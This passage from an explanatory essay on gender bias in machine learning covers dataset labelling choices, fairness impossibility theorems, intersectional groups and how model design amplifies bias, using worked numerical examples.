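The team must also choose its categories, and many teams borrow them. ImageNet, a very well-known image collection, took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words. Birhane points out that datasets inherit unquestioned assumptions from such sources. This team picks "female" and "male" because its customers' software has a field with those two options. That suits the customers and people who fit either category, but not people who fit neither.

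Three annotators then label each photograph, and the majority decides. If each annotator independently makes a mistake with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

Having annotators vote on a face's gender works very well for faces they rarely misread and badly for the rest. In a hypothetical case, an annotator mistakes a typical-looking man for a woman 2% of the time and a less typical-looking man 30% of the time.

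| | Typical man | Man whom annotators often misread |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator gives the wrong label | 2% | 30% |
| The majority of three gives the wrong label | 0.1% | 22% |
| The three disagree | 6% | 63% |

Voting has removed almost all the errors for typical men but only about a quarter of the errors for the others. If each annotator were wrong about someone more than half the time, voting would make that person's label less accurate. Voting also helps less when annotators share the same idea of what a man looks like, because their mistakes are not independent.

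Finally, the team decides which photographs to exclude. Teams like clean labels, so this one discards every photograph on which its annotators disagreed. This removes 6% of the typical men and 63% of the men whom annotators often misread. If the team draws its test photographs from what remains, the program will score well partly because most of the hard cases are gone. All of this can happen even if nobody on the team is prejudiced.

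In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) made different choices when they built a dataset to test commercial programs. They collected 2,450 faces from public Instagram posts, 350 for each of seven hashtags such as #woman, #transman and #nonbinary, and used the hashtags as labels so that no stranger had to guess their gender. They kept no usernames, deleted the images after the analysis and did not publish the dataset. This protected the people in the photographs, but other researchers can't check the labels or reuse the images. The dataset also excluded people who don't announce their gender in a hashtag.

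### A balanced set can still leave people out

*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) reviewed 58 papers published between 1995 and 2017 that developed or tested programs for recognising gender in images. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having exactly two categories, 72.4% treated it as unchangeable, and 60.3% treated it as a matter of visible physical features. One paper reported a suspicion that a picture tagged as female showed "a man in a wig". Keyes counted a paper as binary if it used only two labels without comment, so the figures are better evidence of what researchers did than of what they believed.

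Scheuerman and colleagues measured some of the consequences in programs sold by Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the programs correctly classified 98.3% of the #woman photographs, 97.6% of #man, 87.3% of #transwoman and 70.5% of #transman. An auditor who compared only #woman and #man would find a gap of less than one percentage point and might call the programs fair. The researchers put accuracy at zero for #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary without running a test, because the programs could answer only "male" or "female".

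The low scores for trans men and the zero for non-binary people have different causes. Scheuerman and colleagues think the companies' training data probably contained few or no trans people who did not look the way people usually expect. If so, the low scores come from representation bias, and more photographs of trans people would probably help. The zero comes from using only two labels, as the programs in *Gender Shades* also did, so more photographs would not change it.

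A dataset can have equal numbers of "female" and "male" labels and still mislabel non-binary people. For example, a set of 10,000 photographs might show 4,900 women, 4,900 men and 200 non-binary people. If annotators label half of the non-binary people female and half male, the set will have 5,000 "female" and 5,000 "male" faces. A program that reproduces every label will score 100% despite being wrong about 200 people, because the test uses the same two labels as the training. In a set ten times as large, it would be wrong about 2,000 people and still score 100%.

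Adding a third label would let the program give a correct answer, but annotators would still be guessing from people's looks. In an essay for the magazine *Logic*, Keyes argues that nobody can tell a person's gender from their appearance. If that is right, the only good source for the label is the person, and no dataset can fix a program that guesses gender from a photograph.

Keyes argues that mistakes concentrated on one group are discrimination, even if every program makes mistakes and these affect few people. This is especially so when the group meets the same mistake in most other places. Developers have proposed using gender recognition to control entry to toilets and to decide whether a billboard advertises cars or dresses. If these systems misclassified a trans man as a woman, a guard could be called to remove him from the men's toilet, and the billboard could switch to dresses.

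Critics of gender categories also rely on them to measure errors. *Gender Shades* exposed the high error rate for darker-skinned women by sorting faces into female and male. Scheuerman and colleagues merged #man with #transman, and #woman with #transwoman, to decide which answers counted as correct, though they acknowledged the problems with doing so. A dataset with no gender labels would hide error gaps without removing them. Trans people also differ in what they want from programs that classify gender. Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that some trans women might find it affirming to be classified as female.

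### Three claims of different strength

The critics' arguments support at least three claims:

- **Weak:** every dataset reflects somebody's choices.
- **Middle:** no choice of data serves everyone equally well.
- **Strong:** the idea of unbiased data makes no sense.

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts the weak claim that human choices shape data. Gitelman and Jackson call it a truism that nobody is likely to dispute, and a review of *Data Feminism* in *American Scientist* (2021) describes data as the product of many small choices that add up. This claim is compatible with the view that data is the main cause of gender bias, because the data may be how people's choices about whom to photograph and how to label them reach the model. *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) holds both that algorithmic objectivity is a myth and that discrimination by AI comes largely from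 data. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, even say that the available data determines what facial analysis can do, which is similar to Yann LeCun's position.

Miceli and colleagues come close to the middle claim when they say that accurate and seemingly "debiased" systems are still not good for everyone. Keyes and Scheuerman's results support the claim for programs that guess gender, but examples can't prove a claim about all datasets. One possible exception is a camera that finds faces only to focus on them. It needs no gender labels, and with a good enough set of photographs it might work equally well for everybody. The claim is most convincing where one goal has to be traded for another, as when asking for consent halved the share of trans people in the set. There are also mathematical proofs that some measures of fairness conflict with each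 other.

Miceli and colleagues make the strong claim that "there is no neutral data" and that data always remains biased. They quote a standard definition of data bias as a systematic distortion, which researchers can measure by comparing a sample with reference samples from elsewhere. They argue that this definition assumes data has an absolute true value from which it can depart. They reject that assumption because, in their view, data never represents an absolute truth.

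Their argument seems to use "bias" in two senses. If bias is a departure from the truth and there is no truth to depart from, then data can be neither biased nor unbiased. If bias means reflecting somebody's point of view, then all data is biased, but this only restates the weak claim. The definition they criticise also requires less than they suppose. It needs only a reference, which people can choose to suit a purpose without believing that it is the absolute truth.

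Scheuerman and colleagues' Instagram set had as many trans men as men, so it would be badly biased as a sample of Instagram's users. But it was much better than a representative sample would have been for measuring how often a program misclassifies trans men. If a program classifies 70% of trans men correctly, 350 photographs of them are enough to estimate that rate to within about 5 percentage points. In a representative set of 2,450 photographs where one person in a hundred was a trans man, only about 25 would show trans men, and the margin of error would be about 18 points.

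Calling a dataset "unbiased" therefore makes sense when the speaker specifies a purpose and a reference distribution. The strong claim is right about uses of the word that specify neither, as when a company advertises unbiased training data without further explanation. But the claim doesn't show that data is a minor cause of gender bias. Northcott's measure of a cause's strength requires a stated alternative for comparison, and the alternative dataset can involve as many human choices as the original. If a model retrained on the alternative treats women and men more alike, the original data was contributing to the difference in treatment.

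### Whether any dataset is better than another

Most of the critics who say that no dataset is neutral deny that their view leaves no grounds for preferring one dataset to another. If it did, a firm could defend a record of biased hiring as one perspective among many. Some critics rejected this conclusion long before machine learning made it pressing. Haraway called relativism "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally", and considered it another version of the god trick. She said she wanted better accounts of the world. Gitelman and Jackson say that data can be better or worse, and that their criticism of objectivity does not mean that objectivity is bad or a myth.

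Election polls show why the conclusion doesn't follow. *Impact of Biases in Big Data* (Glauner, Valtchev and State, 2018) describes how a magazine polled millions of people before the 1936 American presidential election and got the result entirely wrong. George Gallup predicted it correctly by polling about 3,000 people he had selected. Both polls involved choices about whom to ask, but the election showed that Gallup's choices were better.

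Often there is no outcome, such as an election result, against which to check a dataset. For example, no count can establish what "a suitable candidate" means. The philosophers of science Sandra Harding and Helen Longino developed accounts of objectivity that can help in such cases.

Harding argued in the early 1990s that the usual way of making research objective is too weak. Scientists repeat one another's work, which catches errors that differ between researchers but misses assumptions they all share. The majority vote among annotators likewise corrects one person's slip but not an idea of a man's face that all three share. Harding's "strong objectivity" requires researchers to examine their own assumptions as critically as they examine their subject, and to start from the lives of people whom the research usually overlooks. For the face set, the team would ask people whose gender strangers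 often mistake to examine the categories before anyone labelled a picture.

This does not settle whose view to start from when members of an overlooked group disagree. Keyes, who is trans, warns readers not to take *The Misgendering Machines* as "the trans view" of the technology.

Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that objectivity is a property of communities, not individuals. A community is more objective the better it meets four conditions: it has recognised places for criticism, its members change their views in response to criticism, they share standards that critics can appeal to, and qualified members have equal intellectual authority. People with different assumptions can expose each other's, so no one has to be neutral.

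Longino's conditions provide a way to compare how data is made. An annotator who risks a ban for questioning the instructions has no recognised place to criticise them and very little authority. A project that lets annotators object meets both conditions better, and its data may improve too. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The data-production dispositif*, companies that accepted feedback from workers found and corrected errors more quickly. Some recent work tries to build such feedback into the process. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), for example, presents annotation workshops with participants as a feminist practice.

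People who build systems need something they can measure, and neither account gives them a way to score a dataset. Glauner and colleagues define bias as any difference between the distributions of the training data and the test data. Engineers can calculate this difference and often correct it. But under this definition, a fault that both sets share doesn't count as bias. In the balanced set of 10,000 faces, the training and test data could match perfectly even if every non-binary person were mislabeled.

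The computer scientist Carole Goble defends a more modest kind of measurement in *Five views on the foundations of data science*. She helped write the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data and software) and reusable. Programs can now check much of this. Goble describes FAIR as a contract between the people who create data and those who reuse it, and says that no universal set of metrics can replace that contract. Her view fits the idea that a dataset's quality depends on its purpose. But FAIR was not designed to detect gender bias, and a dataset of faces with only two gender labels could meet all four requirements.

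People can accept that no choice is neutral and still measure fairness. In the same article, McCradden both endorses Birhane's argument and wants data scientists to test whether their systems are fair. She writes that if they neglect to measure, they are actively choosing against safety and equality.

The standard for judging a dataset remains in dispute. *Not all biases are bad* (2021), a paper on machine learning in radiology, argues that social influence on data is not a problem in itself and that only unjust biases are objectionable. On that view, if doctors had been missing women's illnesses, a dataset with extra scans from women could be better than one that matches the population. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues against imposing egalitarian standards of this kind. Its main example is a bank whose program approves fewer loans for an ethnic minority because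 discrimination in education, housing and work has left its members less able to repay. People could agree on every number in the bank's records and still disagree about whether the records are biased. Some would call the program unbiased because it predicts repayment accurately, and others would call it biased because it adds to an existing injustice.

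## Whether a dataset can be equally fair to everyone

A mathematical argument might prove that no choice of data serves everyone equally well, which examples cannot do. Such an argument needs an exact definition of "equally fair", and researchers use several. Some compare the gender proportions in a dataset with a reference distribution. Others compare the error rates for women and men of a model trained on the data.

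### One set of nurses, three verdicts

Suppose 880 of a picture library's 1,000 photographs of nurses show women. Women make up 87% of registered nurses in American labour statistics, according to *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026). Suppose also that 70% of the library's searches for nurses that name a gender ask for a male nurse, for the same reason that "male nurse" is more common than "female nurse" in ordinary text.

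| Reference distribution | Women expected in 1,000 photographs | Verdict on a set with 880 |
|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 500 | 380 too many |
| American registered nurses | 870 | 10 too many |
| Users' searches | 300 | 580 too many |

The same photographs can look almost exact or badly skewed, depending on the reference they are compared with. As with the Instagram faces, the right reference depends on the purpose. A program that has to recognise nurses of either gender may need to learn from as many pictures of men as of women. A collection meant to show the profession as it is should match the workforce, and a photo library that wants to satisfy its customers should match their searches.

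Published studies differ in the same way. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) counts any departure from equal shares as bias. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) uses the American workforce as its reference and calls bias "reduced" when the majority gender's share is smaller in the images than in the workforce. By that rule, a set of nurse images with 60% women would count as having reduced bias, though it would describe the profession much less accurately than the library's set does. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019) uses both references.

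The choice of benchmark can even determine whether a technology appears to be improving. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. Compared with an even split between women and men, the oldest version was off by 28.9 points on average and the newest of the four by 29.1, which is no improvement. Compared with the workforce, the average shortfall of women fell from 27.1 points to 20.4.

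Comparing a dataset with the workforce also requires choosing which jobs and which country to use. Women are about 29% of American janitors and building cleaners but about 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. A set of "cleaners" with 60% women would have too many women or too few, depending on which job the word means. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46% and warned readers to treat it with caution. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) groups occupations by their share of women in Finland, and notes that some would fall into a different group in other countries.

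Someone who assumes that a balanced dataset is fairest still has to make these choices. In *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms* (2023), Mittal, Thakral and colleagues scored 60 datasets on that assumption, though they admitted that a balanced dataset may often not be ideal. They used three categories for sex (male, female and other), so a dataset with equal numbers of women and men and nobody else gets only two thirds of the marks for including every group.

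Sometimes, though, people who disagree about the right proportion of women can still agree that a set of images shows too few, because the share is below every plausible reference. Between 1% and 18% of the scientists in Gupta and Brown's images were women, which is less than half, less than the 48% among American scientists, and less even than the roughly 20% among physicists.

### Two assumptions about what data shows

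Choosing a reference often depends on a belief about what lies behind the data. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on, which they call the construct space, from the measurements people actually have, the observed space. Nobody can see the construct space, so anyone who wants to make fair decisions has to assume something about it. They describe two common assumptions:

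- **"What you see is what you get":** the measurements reflect people's real qualities closely.
- **"We're all equal":** groups have nearly the same spread of real qualities, so a large difference in the measurements comes from how people were measured.

Suppose a hospital uses a leadership test to choose ward managers, and men average 75 points while women average 70. An engineer adds 5 points to every woman's score before training a program on the results. This corrects the data if men and women are equally good leaders on average and the test is skewed against women. But if the test is accurate, the change adds an error, because a woman and a man who both deserve 72 points now have 77 and 72.

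Friedler and colleagues show that the two assumptions call for different remedies. Treating people with similar scores similarly is fair if the scores are accurate, but otherwise it passes on the test's distortion. Giving both groups similar results prevents discrimination if the groups are equal, but it is unfair to individuals if the scores were right. They add that methods which change the input data before training can be seen as assuming that "we're all equal". An engineer who equalises a dataset therefore makes that assumption, even if she doesn't mean to.

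Evidence can settle only part of this disagreement. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) notes that the true quality usually can't be measured, although the hospital could at least check whether women who scored 70 manage wards as well as men who scored 75. But Friedler and colleagues also allow a moral reading of "we're all equal", which no test result could refute. On that reading, any real difference between the groups today comes only from circumstances outside people's control, and a fair decision should ignore it.

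*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) treats the assumptions as matters of degree, which suggests that each can also be partly true. If the test caused half of the gap, the right correction would be 2.5 points.

### Why measures of fairness conflict

Even when people agree about the data, they may find that no program trained on it meets all their standards of fairness. The best-known proofs of this came out of a dispute about race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

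Both sides were right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. Four quantities describe a program that flags some people and not others:

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people for whom it is true.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the program misses.
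- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome whom it wrongly flags.

In any group, they satisfy

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If the positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) are the same for two groups but the prevalence (p) differs, the false positive rate (FPR) generally has to differ too. For example, a clinic might use a program to flag patients for a heart condition that half of its male patients and a quarter of its female patients have. The program has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both groups.

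| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the condition | 500 | 250 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Patients without the condition | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |

The program's flags are equally reliable for women and men, and it misses the same share of ill patients in each group. But healthy men get false alarms three times as often as healthy women.

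The clinic can equalise the false positive rates only by creating another gap between women and men. If it flags more women until 20% of the healthy ones get false alarms, while still finding 80% of the ill ones, only 57% of the women it flags will be ill. If it flags fewer men until their false positive rate is also 6.7%, while keeping 80% of their flags correct, it will miss 73% of the men who are ill. Chouldechova found a similar trade-off in the COMPAS data, where equalising false positive rates in this way would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%.

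In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for programs that estimate each person's probability of an outcome. They set three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the women and 30% of the men with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. The average score should be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who don't.

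The core of the proof is short. Call the average score y for people with the outcome and x for people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p

For the clinic's men, with p = 0.5, this becomes x + y = 1. For the women, with p = 0.25, it becomes 3x + y = 1. Both equations can hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means the program gives every ill patient a score of 1 and every healthy patient a score of 0.

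The theorem therefore has two exceptions: perfect prediction and equal base rates. With equal base rates, giving everybody the same score meets all three conditions, though it tells the clinic nothing about individual patients. (Chouldechova's formula has a further exception. A program that never raises a false alarm has a false positive rate of zero in both groups, even if it misses many cases.)

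Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) discusses. If the clinic's program wrongly flagged 20% of healthy patients and missed 20% of ill patients in both groups, it would flag 50% of the men but 35% of the women.

When the base rates really differ, careful data collection can't get around these results. But the recorded base rates may be wrong. Chouldechova warns that her data records whether police caught people reoffending, not whether they reoffended. If doctors at the clinic missed half of the women's cases, the true base rates are equal, and correcting the diagnoses would make it possible to meet all the conditions at once. The conflict would then have come from label bias rather than from a real difference in base rates.

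### More groups than photographs

So far there have been only two groups, but "everyone" includes many more. A dataset of 500 Black men and 500 white women is balanced by both gender and race, yet it contains no Black women. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in a program that accepts only Black men and white women. The program accepts half of each gender and half of each race, so an audit that checks gender and race separately shows no disparity.

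The obvious remedy is to balance every combination. With k attributes that each have two values, there are 2ᵏ combinations:

| Attributes | Combinations | Photographs needed, at 100 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 400 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 105 million |

Twenty attributes is not many, since age, skin tone, glasses, clothing, background and any other visual cue that goes along with gender would all count. Some combinations would describe hardly anybody. No one can balance a dataset this completely for more than a few attributes.

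No program that makes mistakes can be fair to every possible group because, as Kearns and colleagues observe, one can always accuse it of being unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong. This proves the critics' claim only in a trivial sense, since nobody could have named that group in advance. Kearns and colleagues instead ask for fairness across a very large family of groups that simple rules can define, such as combinations of race, gender and age.

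They prove that finding the worst-treated group in such a family of groups is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods did well enough in practice. They trained programs on a dataset about crime in American communities, keeping false positive rates roughly equal across a huge number of groups defined by 18 attributes, and the programs still made useful predictions.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) does something similar for probabilities. A program might give every woman a 50% risk of an illness when the true risk is 10% for younger women and 90% for older ones. If the two groups are the same size, the scores are calibrated for women as a whole but badly wrong for nearly every woman. The paper's method requires calibration on many overlapping groups at once, which would expose the mistake. Methods like these adjust the program,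 so they don't need a dataset with equal numbers in every combination.

Fairness is hard to measure for very small groups, because a few chance errors can look like extreme unfairness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports a gap of 1.000, the largest possible, between the error rates of the best- and worst-treated groups in one model of the COMPAS data. Excluding the smallest groups reduced the gap to 0.296.

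### From predictions to datasets

The impossibility theorems are about a program's predictions, not the data used to train it. Two firms can train different programs on the same photographs and choose different measures of fairness. To apply the theorems to data, critics need a further premise, such as that a dataset is fair only if every program people might build from it is fair.

Two papers come close to showing this. Both study representations, which are ways of encoding each person for a program, such as the columns of a spreadsheet. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no representation can guarantee fairness across different tasks. If 40% of the women and 40% of the men in a bank's records own a home, a program that approves only homeowners will approve both groups at the same rate. But if the bank uses it at a branch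 where 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants own a home, it will approve men at twice the rate of women. Nobody can prevent this in advance without knowing who will apply.

Lechner and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, no representation can guarantee equal error rates on two different tasks and still allow accurate predictions for both, even for a fixed population. This is probably the closest formal result to the claim that no dataset is fair for every use.

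*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) examines whether the features used for a single task can make any program built on them fair. To do this, the features must look the same for both groups, overall and among people with each outcome. When base rates differ between the groups, such features carry no information about the outcome. The paper also proves that, as long as the groups' data differs in some way, passing a finite list of fairness tests never guarantees passing the next one. In the paper's experiments on the COMPAS data, however, the remaining unfairness was too small to measure after only two well-chosen tests.

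Whether critics can justify the further step depends on who will use the data. Lechner and colleagues distinguish users who want to discriminate, users who care only about accuracy and users who are trying to be fair. All three might use a public dataset that anyone can download, so it makes sense to ask what the worst user could do with it. A hospital that collects records for its own program needs to know only that a careful engineer could build a fair program from them. The theorems do not rule out such records, provided the hospital can decide which measure of fairness matters most.

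The argument also does not apply to some systems. Base rates do not differ for a camera that finds faces only to focus on them, because all women and all men have faces. An image generator has no true answer to match when a user asks for "a nurse", so it has no false positives to equalise. Its fairness depends mostly on the choice of reference distribution.

### Whether approximate fairness is enough

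The main reply to the theorems is that exact equality is unnecessary. If 45% of the clinic's women had the heart condition instead of 25%, their false positive rate would be 16.4%, compared with 20% for men. Many doctors would accept that gap of 3.6 percentage points.

Matsui Smola and Smola calculate the smallest possible price. For a program that flags people, take the gap in selection rates and add the larger of the gaps in false positive rates and in the share of true cases found. This total can't be less than the difference in base rates multiplied by how informative the program is, meaning the share of ill patients it flags minus the share of healthy ones. For the clinic's program with equal error rates, that is

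0.25 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.15

The program flags 50% of the men and 35% of the women, so the gap is exactly this minimum of 15 points. If the base rates differed by 5 points, the minimum would be 3.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of PPV, FPR and FNR that are mathematically possible when each may differ between groups by a few points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations were possible as long as the groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart. They then looked for fair selections in real datasets. When the groups were women and men, they found fair selections at every selection size when predicting who had a job in New York (44% of women and 49% of men) and who would default on a loan in Taiwan (21% of women and 24% of men).

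Fairness was harder to achieve in other datasets. In a Bangladeshi diabetes dataset, 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the outcome, and fair selections existed only when the program picked between 5% and 10% of patients. On one Ukrainian school test, the groups' rates were much closer, at 4% and 11%, but no selection was fair. Bell and colleagues found that fairness is easier to achieve when base rates are near 50%. Fairness tends to be harder to achieve for intersecting groups, such as Black women, because dividing people into smaller groups usually reveals larger differences in base rates.

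This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that approximate fairness requires roughly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Bell and colleagues show that base rates can differ by a fair amount and still allow approximate fairness. However, they searched for fair selections using the true outcomes, which a real program doesn't have. Their results show that a fair selection exists, but an engineer still has to find a way to produce it.

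*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports uneven results from fairness corrections. On a dataset about students, one correction reduced the gap in error rates by 64%, while another, aimed at selection rates, reduced it by only 9%. On a health dataset with a different model, the first reduced the gap by 12% and the second by 81%. On a loan dataset, the model had predicted default for poorer borrowers almost three times as often as for richer ones. A correction brought the ratio of these selection rates close to 1 by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, which the ratio alone does not show.

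When women and men have similar base rates, then, the theorems give little reason to think that a dataset must serve one of them badly. When the base rates are far apart, someone has to decide who will bear the errors. Matsui Smola and Smola trace this kind of unfairness to the data and not to the algorithm, but the data in their proof includes real differences between groups, such as how often women and men have a disease. Collecting better records would not remove those differences, so the proof does not necessarily support the view that biased data is the main cause.

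## The view that design and deployment create bias too

Impossibility proofs set limits on what any program can do with given data. How close a particular program comes to those limits depends on how engineers build it and how companies use it. Some researchers argue that these choices produce much of the bias that people blame on data.

The best-known statement of this view is *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), by Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain. She calls it a "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model only reflects the bias in its dataset and adds none of its own. She argues that builders can repair a dataset only if they know in advance which characteristics of people lie behind the bias and have complete labels for those characteristics and for anything that could stand in for them. She adds that they seldom have this knowledge or these labels.

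A company with ten million photographs from the web might suspect gender bias and pay people to label the gender of those pictured. A network could still infer gender from hairstyles, clothes or make-up, so the company would need labels for those too. Hooker adds that labels for race and gender have gaps and mistakes, because datasets define these categories inconsistently and many people find questions about them intrusive.

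Some bias will therefore usually remain in the data, and the model's design can increase or reduce it. Hooker compares training a model to building a house with a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms. A network that must lose some accuracy tends to lose it on rare kinds of examples, because mistakes there barely affect average accuracy. She also thinks calling bias a dataset problem lets model designers treat it as someone else's responsibility.

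Her two conditions are good reasons to doubt that better data will be enough to remedy bias, but they don't show how much of it comes from design. Missing labels also make it harder to check whether a design choice has widened a gap between women and men, although a test set needs far fewer labels than a training set. Hooker does not advise ignoring the data. Nieto, Larrazabal and colleagues (2021) agree with her in *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning*, even though they had earlier warned that gender imbalance in medical images produces biased programs. Data matters, they write, but it is "definitely not the only factor".

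### Always choosing the likeliest answer

The simplest way for design to add bias is through the rule that turns a probability into an answer. Suppose 70% of the training pictures for "florist" show women, and a program has to guess a florist's gender with nothing else to go on. If it always answers "woman", it will be right 70% of the time. If it answers "woman" 70% of the time and "man" 30% of the time, it will be right in only

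0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of cases. Engineers who reward accuracy will get the program that always answers "woman", and 70% will have become 100%. Both programs learned the same proportion from the same pictures.

A defender of the data view can correctly reply that the rule only enlarges an imbalance that was already there. The data does determine the direction of the bias in this case, but its size comes from the rule and hardly depends on how large the imbalance is. If 51% of the pictures showed women, which few auditors would worry about, the most likely answer would still be "woman" every time.

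Most programs have more information to use, because they are given the picture. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) used a collection of about 60,000 pictures of 212 activities, each labeled with the activity and who was doing it. They trained a program to predict both labels. For each activity, they then compared men's share of the people doing it in the training pictures with men's share in the program's predictions for new pictures.

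| Activity | Men's share in training | Men's share in predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 33% | 16% |
| Serving | 40% | 12% |
| Tuning | 88% | 100% |

Women outnumbered men among the cooks by two to one in the training pictures and by about five to one in the predictions. The program scored the activity and the person together, so when a picture was unclear, a kitchen could count as evidence that the person was a woman. In a hypothetical case where the program identified the cook's gender correctly in half of the cooking pictures and labelled the cook a woman in the other half, men's share would fall from 33% to 16.5%, close to the real result.

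Cooking was an extreme case. The activities' gender skew grew by 5 percentage points on average, and fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. The skew grew by 7.2 points for activities that were already at least 70% one gender. In a second test, on objects photographed with people, the average increase was 3.6 points, and about two thirds of the objects showed amplification. Researchers have also measured amplification in image generators, which usually produce varied pictures instead of always returning the likeliest one.

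Zhao and colleagues then reduced the amplification without changing the data or retraining the model. They constrained the last step so that the program labeled all the test pictures together, with the aim of keeping each activity's gender proportions within 5 percentage points of those in the training data. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects. Accuracy on activities fell only from 24.14% to 24.01%.

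The constraint aimed to restore the training proportions, so even if it had worked perfectly, there would still have been two women for every man among the cooks. Women's lead over men was 34 percentage points in the training pictures and 68 in the predictions. A better rule would have removed half of the predicted lead, while evenly balanced pictures might have removed nearly all of it, although later experiments found that some amplification can remain after balancing. Splitting the blame equally between the data and the rule would therefore be the mistake Northcott warned against.

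### Training time and model size

How much a model amplifies bias also depends on design choices that engineers rarely connect with fairness. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) tested several of these choices on a simple image task in which the researchers controlled how biased the data was. Models with many adjustable numbers could amplify the bias, but models with too few could amplify it even more. Too little regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, could also amplify bias, and too much could amplify it more.

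Training time mattered most when a person's group was easier to recognise than what the model was supposed to learn. If a network learning to tell nurses from doctors can more easily tell women from men, gender is a useful shortcut at first, and the network may keep relying on it if training stops early. In the study's experiments, such models amplified bias heavily in the early stages of training. Hooker similarly argues that networks tend to learn rare examples late, so stopping early harms performance on those examples the most.

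These faults take little extra work to correct, since engineers already try several model sizes, penalties and training times and usually pick the model with the best overall accuracy. They could measure amplification in the same trials. But people who hold the data view can give the same reply here, because the researchers had put a bias into the data for the models to amplify.

### One model for two groups

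A single formula can serve women and men unequally even when the dataset is balanced and every record is correct, as in Suresh and Guttag's example of the diabetes measure HbA1c. Suppose a clinic wants to predict the right dose of a drug from a blood measurement. For each unit a patient's measurement is above average, the right dose rises by 1 milligram for men and 3 milligrams for women. The measurements also vary more among men, with a variance of 2 for men and 1 for women.

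An engineer leaves gender out, perhaps because that seems fairer, and fits a single slope w for everybody. Training minimises

2(w − 1)² + (w − 3)²

where the first term comes from the men and the second from the women. The smallest total is at w = 5/3. The men's average squared error is then 2 × (2/3)² = 0.89, and the women's is (4/3)² = 1.78, which is twice as large. The men's measurements are more spread out, so they pull the slope towards the men's value. Adding more patients of both genders would change nothing. If the engineer fitted a separate slope for each gender, both errors would be zero.

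Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, describe a related problem with neural networks, which tend to favour simple patterns. They compare a group whose examples a straight line can sort correctly with a group that needs a curved boundary. A network trained only on the simple group is more accurate than one trained only on the complex group. When a single network learns from both groups, the gap in accuracy between the groups can be larger than the gap between the two separate networks.

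Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, used simplified models to work out when training one model on two groups should widen the gap between their errors. They divide the gap under one shared model by the gap under separate models. If separate models had errors of 4% for men and 6% for women, and a shared model had errors of 5% and 12%, the ratio would be 7/2, or 3.5. A ratio above 1 means that sharing the model has amplified the gap. The theory predicts that this can happen even when the groups are equally large and the data contains no misleading correlations. Stopping training at the right time, or choosing the right regularization penalty, can prevent it in some cases. Some other gaps persist however large the model is.

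The data view's reply does not rebut this case. The data contains a difference between the groups, but the difference is real and an accurate record should include it. The dataset has neither too few women nor distorted labels. The fault lies in using one formula for two groups that need different ones. It is much less clear how often this causes gender bias in practice. Subramonian and colleagues checked their theory on artificial data and coloured pictures of handwritten digits, and they warn that real networks may amplify bias in other ways.

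### Removing a network's weights

Companies often shrink a network to run it on a phone or to reduce operating costs. One method is pruning, which sets most of the network's weights to zero. Pruning can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, but accuracy may fall more for some groups than for others.

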